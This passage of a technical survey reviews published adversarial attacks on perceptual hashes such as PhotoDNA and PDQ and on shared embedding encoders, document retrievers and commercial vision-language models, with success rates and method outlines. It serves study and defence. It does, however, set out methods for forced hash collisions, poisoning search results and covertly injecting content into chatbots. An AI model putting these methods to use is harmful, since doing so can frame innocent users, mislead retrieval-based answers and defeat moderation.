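The paper gives two different success rates for PhotoDNA without explaining the difference. The text reports that 17 of the 30 runs, or 57 per cent, reached the threshold within 20,000 rounds. In the tables, even the least successful of four variants of the attack reached it in 83 per cent of runs. It is safest to quote both figures. The text also states that all runs could reach a perfect collision within 20,000 rounds, but that fits only PDQ, because the closest PhotoDNA result was still 342 away from its target.

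With so few pairs, the uncertainty is large. The 95 per cent interval for a result of 17 out of 30 is about 39 to 73 per cent, and for 27 out of 30 it is about 74 to 97 per cent. For PDQ's perfect score, the lower bound is 89 per cent.

The PDQ result depends heavily on the threshold. PDQ's documentation recommends a limit of 31 bits, but Prokos and colleagues allowed 90. In one of their examples, the original picture was 112 bits from the target and the altered one was 88. The attack brought the picture 24 bits closer, but it would have needed to bring it 81 bits closer to match under the recommended limit.

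The attack could reduce the distance further, reaching a perfect collision for every PDQ pair, but the noise became obvious. In another PDQ example, the distance fell from 120 to 88, then 38, then 0, and the picture became much noisier at each stage. In these experiments, an attacker could therefore beat the recommended threshold, but not with a picture that would pass for an ordinary photo, which is a serious limitation if the attacker needs a stranger to forward it.

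The attack degraded images less under PhotoDNA. The hashes of one pair started 6,162 apart, and the attack reduced this distance to 1,797, then 963, then 342, with only slight loss of image quality. A PhotoDNA hash has 144 numbers, so a threshold of 1,800 allows an average difference of 12.5 per number, while a distance of 342 is an average difference of about 2.4. A threshold stricter than 1,800 would not necessarily have stopped this attack.

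Prokos and colleagues judged PDQ to be "somewhat more robust" than PhotoDNA, even though every PDQ attack succeeded and some PhotoDNA attacks did not. They attribute the difference to PDQ's coarse digest. A small change to a picture often leaves all 256 bits the same, so the attacker learns nothing from it and has to make larger, more visible changes. PhotoDNA's digest responds to smaller changes, which let the attack approach its target smoothly.

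Among the black-box methods, the best variant of the paper's own way of estimating gradients succeeded on 90 per cent of the PhotoDNA pairs, and an established alternative succeeded on 63 per cent. A method that moves a swarm of candidate alterations at random succeeded on 3 per cent, and attacks prepared on a surrogate network failed on every pair.

The run times are a poor measure of how hard the hashes are to attack. The PhotoDNA attacks ran on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card, and the PDQ attacks ran on a 72-core machine with slow hashing code. Prokos and colleagues expected better engineering to shorten both. They also attacked PDQ as a black box, although its design is public and they could have used white-box methods. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer had already produced exact collisions in 97.3 per cent of cases on the 256-bit version of pHash, which works on much the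 same principle as PDQ. Their result suggests that a white-box attack on PDQ would do better than the black-box attack, which produced noisy pictures.

*Atkscopes* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the attack in another way, by altering regions whose size is adjusted to suit the hash. Most earlier attacks altered pixels individually. NeuralHash responds to fine detail, but PhotoDNA measures medium-sized cells and PDQ measures patterns that span the whole picture. Changing one pixel hardly affects such patterns, so pixel-by-pixel attacks waste most of their effort. *Atkscopes* reports forced matches on PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and pHash, with higher success rates and fewer rounds than earlier attacks. It assumes the attacker knows the target digest and the matching threshold.

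This weakens the case that PDQ is relatively robust. If PDQ was hard to attack partly because the changes were made at the wrong scale, then some of the noise in the earlier PDQ pictures came from a flaw in the attack rather than a property of the hash.

### PhotoDNA with a mathematical description

Prokos and colleagues treated PhotoDNA as a black box because they understood each number in its digest as a sum that works like a count, which changes in jumps and has no gradient. In their 2023 paper, they described the surfaces of perceptual hashes as highly non-smooth and argued that this made most black-box attacks from machine learning fail.

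That view was wrong for PhotoDNA. The description that Deryck and colleagues published in March 2026 shows a function that is differentiable and piecewise linear, meaning that each number in the digest is a fixed weighted sum of pixel brightnesses as long as the image changes only within certain limits, and a different weighted sum beyond them. This fits a design that adds up leftward and rightward changes in brightness separately, because a difference that changes sign moves from one total to the other.

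Linearity helps an attacker even more than differentiability does. A gradient gives only a direction, which the attacker must recalculate after each small step, whereas a linear function lets the attacker work out the effect of a large change in advance. Matching a PhotoDNA digest exactly means satisfying 144 conditions, one for each number in the digest. A photo of 400 by 400 pixels has 160,000 brightness values that the attacker can adjust, so there will usually be a great many solutions, and the attacker can look for the one that alters the picture least. Deryck and colleagues used quadratic programming, a standard branch of optimisation for problems of this kind, alongside gradient methods.

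The function ignores hue, so the attacker can also shift colour between red, green and blue without affecting the match. Another weakness is that pictures with an all-zero digest are trivial to find. This is expected, because the function measures edges and a blank picture has none.

Deryck and colleagues tested their attacks on a large and varied set of images, using both their own description of PhotoDNA and the program itself. They report exact second preimages, success rates "close or equal to 100%", and run times of seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. The earlier attack took about four hours and produced only near-matches.

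Moving from near-matches to exact ones probably matters more than the gain in speed. Every earlier result on PhotoDNA was open to the objection that Microsoft might use a stricter threshold than the researchers did. An exact match has a distance of zero, so it counts as a match under any threshold. Deryck and colleagues call their exact second preimages visually appealing, but found that they could improve the image quality further when the threshold allowed a near-match.

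PhotoDNA's long digest did not protect it from targeted collisions either. At 1,152 bits, the digest is 12 times as long as NeuralHash's and more than four times as long as PDQ's. In their Microsoft report of February 2026, Young and colleagues listed crafted false matches among the known weaknesses of perceptual hashes and suggested finer image blocks and longer digests as a possible mitigation. A longer digest gives the attacker more conditions to satisfy, but an attacker can probably still satisfy them as long as the hash function stays nearly linear and pixels greatly outnumber the conditions.

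Microsoft has said little in public about the March attacks. According to CyberInsider, the researchers told the company about their findings in advance, and Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks affect the version of PhotoDNA now in use. The report gives no details, for safety reasons. The paper also covers evasion and the recovery of rough shapes from a digest, so the attacks Microsoft confirmed may not include the targeted collisions.

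Other evidence also suggests that the research applies to the real system. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who studied collisions between unaltered photos, obtained their PhotoDNA results from leaked code, but state that the results are accurate for the currently deployed version. They describe their discussions with Microsoft as constructive. If the leaked and deployed functions give the same results on ordinary photos, they probably give similar results on altered ones. Apple reproduced all of Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's NeuralHash results and told them it was looking for solutions.

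An open letter on the European scanning proposals, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), cites the recent PhotoDNA research and warns that targeted attacks could produce false accusations against "hundreds of thousands of users". It had 594 signatories from 34 countries on 1 December. The experiments show that one person with a laptop can make matching pictures quickly and reliably, but not that an attacker could obtain suitable digests from a guarded database, get the pictures to that many people, and have the resulting reports pass every check. The letter is not wholly independent of the research, since Preneel is its press contact for Belgium.

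### Attack programs that a language model improves

In July 2026, Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues automated part of the attacker's work in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*. They started from existing attack programs and used an evolutionary process guided by a language model to produce variants and select the better ones. The evolved programs need only query access to the hash.

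Krylov and colleagues tested the evolved programs on pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, again with 30 pairs of ImageNet pictures. The programs had success rates similar to or higher than those of existing black-box attacks, needed substantially fewer queries, and altered the pictures less. The researchers ranked the programs by a single score that combined success rate, number of queries and size of the alteration, where lower is better. The best evolved program scored lower than the best starting program after tuning, by 41.2 per cent for NeuralHash, 38.3 per cent for PDQ, 34.0 per cent for pHash and 8.1 per cent for PhotoDNA.

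These percentages measure improvements in score, not success rate. A program could lower its score by using fewer queries or making fainter changes without forcing more matches. The small gain on PhotoDNA also does not show that it is the safest of the four, because the starting program may already have been close to the best that a black-box attack can do, and white-box attacks on PhotoDNA succeed almost every time.

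Deryck and colleagues described PhotoDNA as differentiable, and four months later Krylov and colleagues described hash outputs as non-differentiable. The two statements are compatible if they refer to different stages of the computation. A digest made of whole numbers can change only in jumps, and an attacker who sees only finished digests has to deal with those jumps. An attacker who has the formula can instead work with the values before rounding, which can change smoothly.

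## Published adversarial alignment attacks on shared embedding spaces

Perceptual hashes had been in use for well over a decade before anyone published an exact targeted collision, but researchers attacked shared embedding spaces much sooner after their introduction. Zhang and colleagues attacked ImageBind, an open encoder for six kinds of input, in 2023, the year Meta released it. Researchers have since made single pictures that a search system returns for thousands of unrelated queries, document pages that rank first for questions they don't answer, and photos that commercial chatbots describe as something else.

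### Pictures and sounds with a chosen meaning

Zhang and colleagues drew 100 random items from each of four standard datasets: ImageNet (labelled photos), AudioSet (labelled sounds), AudioCaps (captioned sounds) and LLVIP (street scenes from ordinary and thermal cameras). They shuffled the pairs to give each item a random target, and the attack had to bring the item's embedding close to that target. This is harder than causing any wrong answer, because the attack has to produce a specific one.

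In the main tests, the attacker had white-box access to ImageBind and to AudioCLIP, an older open encoder for images, sounds and text. The attack followed the encoder's gradients, much as the attacks on NeuralHash did. An image file stores each colour value as one of 256 brightness levels. The smallest alteration in the tests changed each value by at most one level, and the standard alteration changed each by at most 16.

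| Pictures and the label in question | ImageBind: mean cosine | ImageBind: gets that label | AudioCLIP: mean cosine | AudioCLIP: gets that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, own label | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Unaltered, attacker's label | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Smallest alteration, attacker's label | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Standard alteration, attacker's label | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

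Changing a photo by one brightness level was enough to place it about twice as close to an unrelated label in ImageBind's embedding space as unaltered photos are to their own labels. ImageBind also assigned the attacker's label to altered photos more reliably than it assigned the right label to unaltered ones. The pictures had hardly changed, and an ordinary image classifier that doesn't use ImageBind still labelled 77 per cent of the altered versions correctly, compared with 85 per cent of the originals.

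Sounds needed a larger change on ImageBind. The smallest alteration succeeded for only 13 per cent of the AudioSet clips, but one ten times as large succeeded for all of them, with a mean cosine of 0.78, compared with 0.11 for real sounds and their labels. On AudioCLIP, the smallest alteration worked for 93 per cent. When the task was to find the caption closest to a sound, the larger alteration brought up the attacker's caption 99 per cent of the time on both encoders. ImageBind never trained on sounds paired with text, so the attack doesn't depend on explicit training pairs.

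The thermal results are weaker evidence because the test used only two labels, "person" and "street", and ImageBind already confused them for 32 per cent of the unaltered images. An alteration half the standard size flipped every label, but even the standard alteration reached a mean cosine of only 0.42. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cosine was low partly because a thermal image has one channel instead of three, which leaves the attacker fewer values to change.

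### Why the attacker can ignore the later task

Every later program works from the same vector, so the white-box attack needs only one objective, to maximise $\cos(E(x'),E(t))$. This objective doesn't involve the label list, search index or generator, so the attacker needs no access to them.

Zhang and colleagues checked this with BindDiffusion, which generates pictures from ImageBind embeddings. They generated pictures from the altered photos and had a separate classifier label them. The attacker's label ranked first for 64 per cent of the pictures and in the top five for 92 per cent. For pictures generated from the unaltered photos, the correct label ranked first for only 42 per cent. The paper states that the test used only photos from which the generator could produce correctly classified pictures, which is hard to reconcile with the 42 per cent figure.

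They tested text generation with PandaGPT, a language model that accepts ImageBind embeddings. The attack aligned thermal street images with the text "A criminal with a gun". PandaGPT handles thermal embeddings badly, so this test used the encoder for ordinary pictures. A second language model then checked whether PandaGPT's descriptions mentioned anything unsafe. It flagged none of the descriptions of unaltered images. For altered images, it flagged 68 per cent according to the paper's table and 64 per cent according to its text.

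Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, repeated the picture-generation test before trying out a defence. The attacker's label ranked first for 62 per cent of the generated pictures and in the top five for 90 per cent. They used the altered photos that the original researchers had released, so the result confirms the measurement but doesn't show how easy it is to make new examples. They also found an average cosine of 0.11 between the ImageBind embeddings of each altered photo and its original, which means the embeddings have almost nothing in common even though the photos look the same to a person.

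### Why generation needs a closer match than labelling

An alteration good enough to change a label can still have no effect on a generator. In three results on ImageBind, the success of picture generation rises with cosine similarity. The first two results come from attacks with only query access, and the third comes from the repeat test by Akbarian and colleagues.

| Mean cosine with the target | Generated picture gets the attacker's label |
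|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0% |
| 0.37 | 38% |
| 0.72 | 62% |

The attack that reached a cosine of only 0.26 still changed the label of 98 per cent of the photos. This is possible because a photo is given whichever label is closest to it, and on ImageBind the cosine between a real photo and its label averages only 0.29.

A generator uses the whole vector. Let $u$ be an embedding of length 1, $t$ the target's embedding, also of length 1, and $c$ the cosine between them. Then $u$ splits into a part along $t$ and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it:

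$$u = c\,t + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;r .$$

The component along the target makes up $c^2$ of the squared length, where $c$ is the cosine with the target. This share is 7 per cent at a cosine of 0.26, 52 per cent at 0.72 and 91 per cent for the white-box attack with the standard alteration.

A real photo scores no better than a weak attack by this measure, since its own label accounts for only about 8 per cent. The two probably differ in the remainder. For a photo of a dog, the remainder is typical of dog photo embeddings, which the generator learned to draw from. Much of a weak attack's remainder presumably still comes from the original picture or is noise. The attacker can't easily produce a natural remainder, but can reduce its effect by moving the embedding much closer to the target.

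### Query access and Amazon's Titan

In the query-only tests, the attacker could read the full embedding of each submitted picture and knew the rival labels. Zhang and colleagues changed the label of 98 per cent of photos on ImageBind and 100 per cent on AudioCLIP. To save queries, they stopped most searches as soon as the label changed, so the final cosines of 0.26 and 0.17 were close to those of real pairs. Letting the search on ImageBind run to its limit of 100,000 queries raised the cosine to 0.37, which was enough for the generator to draw the target in some cases.

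Titan is a commercial embedding model that Amazon offers through an API, and its design is not public. The query-only attack gave photos the attacker's label in 30 per cent of cases. The hybrid attack, which started from pictures prepared on public encoders, succeeded in 42 per cent.

These figures come from 50 photos, not 100. The 95 per cent intervals are about 19 to 44 per cent for the query-only attack and 29 to 56 per cent for the hybrid, so the hybrid's advantage is uncertain. The altered photos reached average cosines of 0.40 and 0.42 with their targets, below the 0.47 that Titan gives real pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested only labelling on Titan. With cosines this low, a generator working from Titan's embeddings might well have produced output that didn't reflect the target.

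The experiment showed that keeping an encoder behind an API does not prevent adversarial alignment. It also suggests that Titan was harder to attack than the open encoders, though nobody outside Amazon can tell whether this was because of its design or because it differed from the encoders the researchers used to develop the attack.

### One item close to thousands of queries

Search systems also suffer from a natural version of this problem. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a few items, called hubs, happen to lie unusually close to many others and turn up for unrelated queries. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) made hubs deliberately in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, which shares several authors with *Adversarial Illusions*. Their attacker might want to show an advertisement to as many users as possible. To make it a hub, the attacker alters it slightly, so that it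 still looks or sounds the same, and adds it to the collection.

In the main experiment, the attacker had white-box access to the encoder and a sample of 100 typical queries, but knew nothing about the other items in the collection. The researchers made 100 hubs for each setting, added them one at a time, and measured how often each came up for the full set of queries.

| Search | Collection | Encoder | Hub ranked first | Hub in top ten |
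|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to picture | 5,000 pictures | ImageBind | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| | | OpenCLIP (ViT version) | 84.4% | 98.9% |
| | | OpenCLIP (ResNet version) | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| | | AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 87.5% |
| Text to sound | 816 clips | ImageBind | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| | | AudioCLIP | 58.0% | 85.8% |
| Picture to picture | 200 bird photos | ImageBind | 5.5% | 87.7% |
| | | OpenCLIP (ViT version) | 4.1% | 90.7% |

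On ImageBind, an adversarial hub was the top result for an average of 21,136 of 25,000 text queries, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub in the same collection.

The effect of the attack depends on how many results the user or program reads, because the hub takes only one place in the list. On ImageBind, it cut the share of queries with a correct picture in first place from 48.4 to 10.9 per cent, but the share with one in the first ten fell only from 81.0 to 79.8 per cent. Someone scanning a page of results would see one odd item, but a program that acts on the top result would usually act on the attacker's.

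It may seem strange that one point can be close to thousands of different queries. The explanation is that the average of many vectors is closer to each of them than they are to one another. Let $q_1,\dots,q_N$ be query embeddings of length 1, let $m$ be their mean, and let $\rho$ be the average cosine between two different queries. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(q_i,m)=\lVert m\rVert=\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}} ,$$

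which is close to $\sqrt{\rho}$ when there are many queries. On ImageBind, two random text queries have an average cosine of 0.219. The formula therefore predicts an average cosine of about 0.47 between a query and the mean, and Zhang, Suya and colleagues measured 0.454. A real picture and its caption average only 0.311. The altered pictures did not reach the mean exactly, but their average cosine with the queries was 0.392, so they were typically closer to a query than the right answer was.

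Image-to-image searches are harder to attack because the correct results are closer to the query. For a photo of a bird, the hub has to beat another photo of the same species, which is a stronger match than a caption would be. The top-ten figures of around 90 per cent are less alarming than they look because the collection held only 200 photos, so a randomly chosen photo would be in the top ten 5 per cent of the time.

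An attacker may prefer a hub that appears only for one topic, since it is more useful for advertising and harder to notice. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tried this on ImageBind with two definitions of a topic. When the topic was every query containing a certain word, the hub came first for 28.6 per cent of those queries and reached the top ten for 61.7 per cent, but it reached the top ten for at most 0.7 per cent of other queries. When the topic was a cluster of queries with similar meanings, the hub came first for all of them, but also for 8.6 per cent of the full query set. The word-based hubs would not stand out by the measure in *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), which describes typical hubs as appearing for 20 to 50 per cent of queries or more, and normal documents for 2 to 5 per cent.

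The attacker can sample queries from somewhere other than the system under attack. Hubs made with captions from a video collection still came first for 35.8 per cent of the picture queries, but hubs made with descriptions of birds did so for only 4.8 per cent. The source mattered less for hubs aimed at a cluster of similar queries, which came first for 72 to 97 per cent of their target queries.

The attack was much weaker without direct access to the encoder. With query access only, the hubs ranked first for 0.7 per cent of queries on ImageBind and 5.0 per cent on the ResNet version of OpenCLIP, whereas query-only attacks against labels in *Adversarial Illusions* succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Hubs prepared on a surrogate worked well when the surrogate closely resembled the target encoder, but hardly worked otherwise.

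The researchers also tested an example picture-search application from Pinecone, a company that sells a database for embeddings. The application used a variant of CLIP that they could not inspect. Hubs prepared on a public version of CLIP came first for 7.5 per cent of queries and in the top five for 31.7 per cent. This collection also held only 200 photos, so an item would be in the top five 2.5 per cent of the time by chance. The application came from a tutorial, so the result is weak evidence about Pinecone's large customers.

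### Poisoned pages in document search

Some newer search systems embed a screenshot of each document page, which preserves tables and charts that plain text would lose. They compare these embeddings with the embedding of a typed question. Many pass the best-matching pages to a language model that writes an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who can add a page to the collection can then influence the answers.

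In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) attacked two document screenshot retrievers, DSE and ColPali, with white-box access. Their collection held about 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages. They took the 100 pages least relevant to the test questions and altered each to rank first for a group of ten similar questions they knew in advance. Every attempt succeeded on both systems, across ten groups of questions and three versions of the attack. In further tests on one page, changes too small to notice easily could still put it in the top five.

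The attacks worked less well on questions the attacker had not seen. A single altered page reached the top ten for 41.9 per cent of them on DSE and 26.4 per cent on ColPali, and came first for 11.8 and 10.3 per cent. The attacks visibly damaged the page, which might not deter someone who only wants to spoil the search results but would defeat an advertiser's purpose. Success varied widely across other document collections. On DSE, one page made with the Wikipedia questions reached the top five for 69 per cent of questions in one collection and for almost none in another.

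In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) set the attacker a harder task, in which the poisoned page had to come up in the search and also make the language model give the attacker's answer. They used a collection of 1,000 pages and compared ColPali and GME, both designed for or trained on document search, with the large version of CLIP, which was not. The table gives the white-box results for the search alone, and the ranges cover three language models.

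| Encoder | One known question: ranked first | One known question: top five | Any question: ranked first | Any question: top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 100% | 100% | 90–98% | 99–100% |
| ColPali | 40–60% | 80–100% | 0% | 5–6% |
| GME | 60–80% | 100% | 0% | 13–19% |

Each figure for a known question comes from only five runs, so one run changes it by 20 percentage points. The contrast is clearer in the columns for any question, where the poisoned page almost always came first on CLIP-L but never did on the two newer encoders.

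Shereen and colleagues relate this to the modality gap. In CLIP's space, pictures and texts form two separate groups, so even a correct page is fairly far from its question, and a page near the middle of the questions can outrank it. ColPali and GME have only a small gap. This fits the measurements on ImageBind, where the hub outranked the true matches because they were so far from their queries.

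The two studies seem to disagree about how well ColPali resists attack. In Zhuang and colleagues' test, one altered page reached the top ten for about a quarter of unseen questions in a collection of 1.2 million. In Shereen and colleagues' test, one altered page reached the top five for only 5 or 6 per cent in a collection of 1,000. Differences between the attacks could explain this. Zhuang and colleagues put no limit on visible damage, targeted only the search, and had about 30,000 sample questions. Shereen and colleagues allowed only faint changes, had 80 questions, and needed the same changes to control the language model as well. Their result therefore shows that ColPali resisted a faint attack that also had to control the language model, not that the encoder resists attacks in general.

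The hidden alterations in the second study failed completely without access to the encoder. Shereen and colleagues had more success with a cruder approach, asking ordinary image generators to produce a page for a single known question. The pages from Google's Gemini ranked first in 60 per cent of runs on ColPali and in every run on CLIP-L and GME, apparently because they contained visible, relevant text. They were less effective at making the language model repeat the attacker's answer.

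The encoder places such pages correctly, near the question they appear to be about, so they are not really cases of adversarial alignment. *Vis-Poison* (2026) likewise uses pictures edited to visibly support a false answer. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) changes only the text stored with the pictures, and reports success rates of up to 91 per cent in tests with four retrieval models and two generators. An operator who removed every hidden alteration would still have to deal with false content.

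Attacks on a shared embedding space can also alter text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) mainly concerns text search and covers eight embedding models, some available only through commercial APIs. It also tests OpenCLIP, with images as queries and captions as results. Adding a few words or word fragments to a text made it appear in the results almost every time.

### How current the attacked encoders are

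The strongest results in this field concern CLIP, ImageBind and AudioCLIP. ImageBind and AudioCLIP date from the early 2020s. CLIP is still widely used, and the large version that Shereen and colleagues attacked was downloaded 7.2 million times in the month to mid-October 2025. A reviewer whose system uses CLIP should accept the results on it as they stand.

ColPali and GME were more recent when researchers attacked them. In May 2025 they ranked 37th and 30th on a leading test of document search, but scored only 6.2 and 3.2 per cent below the best model. *Unlocking Multimodal Document Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists several newer models from Nvidia, Alibaba and others, many based on Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen3-VL. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) reports that one of these, Qwen3-VL-Embedding, matches ColPali-style models that need much more computation.

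The two studies of document search came out before these models, and before Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and EmbeddingGemma 2. If a small modality gap does protect against hubs for all queries, the newer encoders may benefit too, since many of them also process pictures and text in one network, but that is a guess until someone measures it. The small gap protected ColPali and GME much less against attacks on a single known question, and there is no obvious reason it would protect the newer models better.

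### Commercial vision-language models

The most recent evidence concerns chatbots that accept pictures. These combine an image encoder with a language model, which reads the encoder's vectors together with the user's text. Outsiders can't inspect the encoder in a commercial product. In the attacks published since 2025, the attacker alters a photo until public versions of CLIP place it close to a chosen target picture, then submits it to the commercial model without further adjustment.

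In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their own attack and six earlier ones on 24 models, using 1,000 photos and 1,000 random target pictures. The table gives success rates for their attack and two from 2025, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. All three used the same public encoders as surrogates.

| Model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | Method of Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
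| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 48.3% | 80.9% |
| Average of ten commercial models | 36.2% | 44.0% | 77.1% |

The best earlier method had an average success rate of 65.5 per cent on the ten commercial models. Across all 24 models, the new method's success rate ranged from 49.2 per cent on Seed 2.0 to 95.5 per cent on LLaVA 1.6, an older open model.

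The definition of success is fairly generous. The model under attack described both the altered photo and the target picture, and another language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counted as a success. The new method averaged 0.648 on the ten commercial models, so many of the descriptions must have matched the target only in part. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack with a narrower goal, which is to make the model's caption convey a particular sentence. That attack succeeded on GPT-4o, by now an old model, in 81 per cent of cases under a lenient criterion and 74 per cent under a strict one.

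The size of the alteration mattered more here than on ImageBind. The main results used the standard limit of 16 brightness levels. Lowering the limit to 8 cut Nie and colleagues' success rate on six of the commercial models from 81.4 to 47.7 per cent. White-box attacks on ImageBind still worked every time with a limit of 4.

The altered photos also reduced the six models' average accuracy on a standard set of questions about details in pictures, from 60.7 per cent with the original photos to 16.1 per cent. This shows that the models often failed to recognise what was in the original photos, but not that their answers described the attacker's target. The same method made two commercial models miss most of the unsafe pictures in a moderation test.

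Asking the model to reason for longer did not reliably help. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded for 64 per cent of photos when the model answered directly and for 70 per cent when it reasoned at length. Nie and colleagues show one case in which the model described the real photo when it answered directly, but described the attacker's chosen scene after longer reasoning. If the vectors from the image encoder represent the wrong scene, the model has little information with which to correct the error, even if it reasons for longer.

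## Did the hashing record predict the embedding attacks?

By mid-2023, the hashing papers gave close readers good reason to expect that attacks on shared embedding spaces would succeed. The papers were less useful for predicting whether an attack would carry over from one encoder to another, and nothing in them suggested that an altered picture could match its target better than a genuine partner does. Most of the correct forecasts also followed from older research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a neural network err. The hashing and embedding attacks therefore seem to be related more by this common origin than by one having predicted the other.

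Each forecast in the table is based on a result or statement that was public by mid-2023, to limit the influence of hindsight. The last three rows list findings about embeddings that perceptual hashing gave little or no basis for predicting.

| Forecast or finding | Basis in the hashing papers | What happened with embeddings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box access to a neural encoder is enough | Collisions in NeuralHash within hours | Every altered photo got the attacker's label on two open encoders | Right |
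| Query access is enough if the attacker sees numerical scores | Near-matches on PhotoDNA and PDQ by Prokos and colleagues | 98–100% on the open encoders, 30% on Titan, little success with hubs | Mostly right |
| Tolerance of small changes creates the weakness | Argument by Prokos and colleagues | Encoders are tolerant too, but also very sensitive to chosen changes | Right but incomplete |
| Attackers can plant an altered item in the stored collection | Simulation by Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer | Hubs and poisoned document pages | Right |
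| Attacks prepared on a surrogate fail | No matches in 30 pairs on either hash | 88–100% between related encoders | Wrong |
| Attacks carry over only between functions that share parts | Transfer tests by Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer | 88–100% between related encoders, 0–1% between unrelated ones | Right |
| An altered input can match better than a genuine partner | None | Mean cosine of 0.96 against 0.29 | Not predicted |
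| The target can come from another medium | None | Pictures and sounds took on the meaning of chosen text | Not predicted |
| One alteration can mislead many later uses | Only for different hashes built on one network | Labelling, search and generation all failed | Partly predicted |

### Forecasts that held up

The safest forecast was that white-box access would be enough to attack embeddings, since NeuralHash contains an encoder. Struppek and colleagues wrote in 2021 that access to gradients made most of their attacks rather easy, and that the weakness of neural networks might already be "to some extent common knowledge". Most specialists would have made this forecast without reading about hashes, so it is weak evidence that the hashing record was useful.

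Even on NeuralHash, a digest collision and a close embedding are different achievements. The hash's 96 planes divide a space of 128 dimensions, so there are at least 32 independent directions in which an embedding can move without changing a single bit, and two pictures can share a digest while their embeddings are some way apart. Conversely, close embeddings need not share a digest. If the planes had random directions, two embeddings at an angle of $\theta$ degrees would differ on average in

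$$96 \times \frac{\theta}{180}$$

bits. A cosine of 0.96, the average that altered photos reached on ImageBind, is an angle of about 16 degrees. That gives about nine differing bits, too many for a system that requires identical digests. The NeuralHash attacks showed that an attacker can follow an encoder's gradients, but not how close to a chosen point the gradients would lead.

The forecast about queries comes from Prokos and colleagues. Some attacks on classifiers need only the final label, because the attacker can easily find an input that the classifier already puts in the target class and work from there. Finding a picture with a particular digest by chance is much harder, so they scored each attempt by the distance between its digest and the target digest. The query attack on ImageBind and AudioCLIP also used a score, calculated from the returned embeddings, and kept the random changes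 that improved it. Scores were less useful on Titan and for making hubs, which must be close to thousands of queries at once.

Tolerance explains part of the weakness. According to Zhang and colleagues, ImageBind gives a photo and lightly changed copies of it (compressed, blurred or flipped, for example) an average cosine of 0.88. But a faint adversarial change leaves the embedding almost at right angles to the original, so the attack depends on extreme sensitivity to a few unusual changes, the opposite of tolerance. Tolerance probably gives the attacker a slope to follow, as it does with perceptual hashes. Zhang and colleagues also note that an encoder that ignores only very small changes is open to slightly larger ones, while one that ignores larger changes will treat some different pictures as the same.

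The hashing papers stood out more for where they placed the altered picture. In research on adversarial examples, the attacker usually alters the input that the system must judge. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020) instead simulated an attacker who plants an altered picture in the stored database. Hubs and poisoned document pages work the same way, so a reader of the 2020 paper could have predicted these attacks on search systems open to user uploads.

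### Why surrogates failed on hashes and worked on related encoders

The surrogate test in *Squint Hard Enough* is the hashing result most likely to have misled a reader. Prokos and colleagues took the network design of NeuralHash, changed its output to 144 numbers for PhotoDNA and 256 for PDQ, and trained each version to reproduce the real digests of ImageNet pictures. They then used white-box methods to make targeted collisions on these surrogates and tested the altered pictures on the real hashes. None of the 30 pairs matched on either hash. On PDQ, both methods that estimated gradients from queries matched every pair, and even the random swarm matched 37 per cent. With only 30 pairs, the true success rate of the surrogate attack could be as high as about 11 per cent, but that is still well below the rates of the other methods on PDQ.

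Transfer results from Zhang and colleagues indicate that surrogates pose a real threat to a private encoder. They used one encoder to alter photos and measured how often another gave those photos the attacker's label. The tests used two forms of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, one built on the ViT network design and the other on ResNet.

| Encoder used to make the alteration | ImageBind | OpenCLIP (ViT) | AudioCLIP | OpenCLIP (ResNet) |
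|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenCLIP (ViT) | 100% | – | 1% | 0% |
| AudioCLIP | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |
| OpenCLIP (ResNet) | 0% | 0% | 88% | – |
| Both OpenCLIP versions together | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The success rates track how closely the encoders are related. ImageBind's designers started from a ViT version of CLIP and trained the encoders for other media to fit its existing space. AudioCLIP's designers started from a ResNet version and trained it further on sounds and pictures. One of the two OpenCLIP versions is therefore closely related to ImageBind and the other to AudioCLIP. Alterations transfer easily within each pair but almost never between the pairs, although all four encoders do much the same job.

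Further training can stop alterations from carrying over to an encoder derived from a public model. The AudioCLIP in the table is a partly trained version that its makers released for compatibility with CLIP. Alterations did not carry over to the fully trained version, whose space had presumably moved further from CLIP's. An operator therefore can't tell whether an encoder is exposed just from knowing that it derives from a public model or that someone has trained it further.

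A short calculation shows what a surrogate has to get right. Let $E$ be the surrogate and $F$ the real encoder, both with outputs of length 1. Suppose that, after some rotation of the whole space, their outputs for the altered input $x'$ and the target $t$ differ by at most $\eta$. Rotations don't change distances, so

$$\lVert F(x')-F(t)\rVert \le \lVert E(x')-E(t)\rVert + 2\eta .$$

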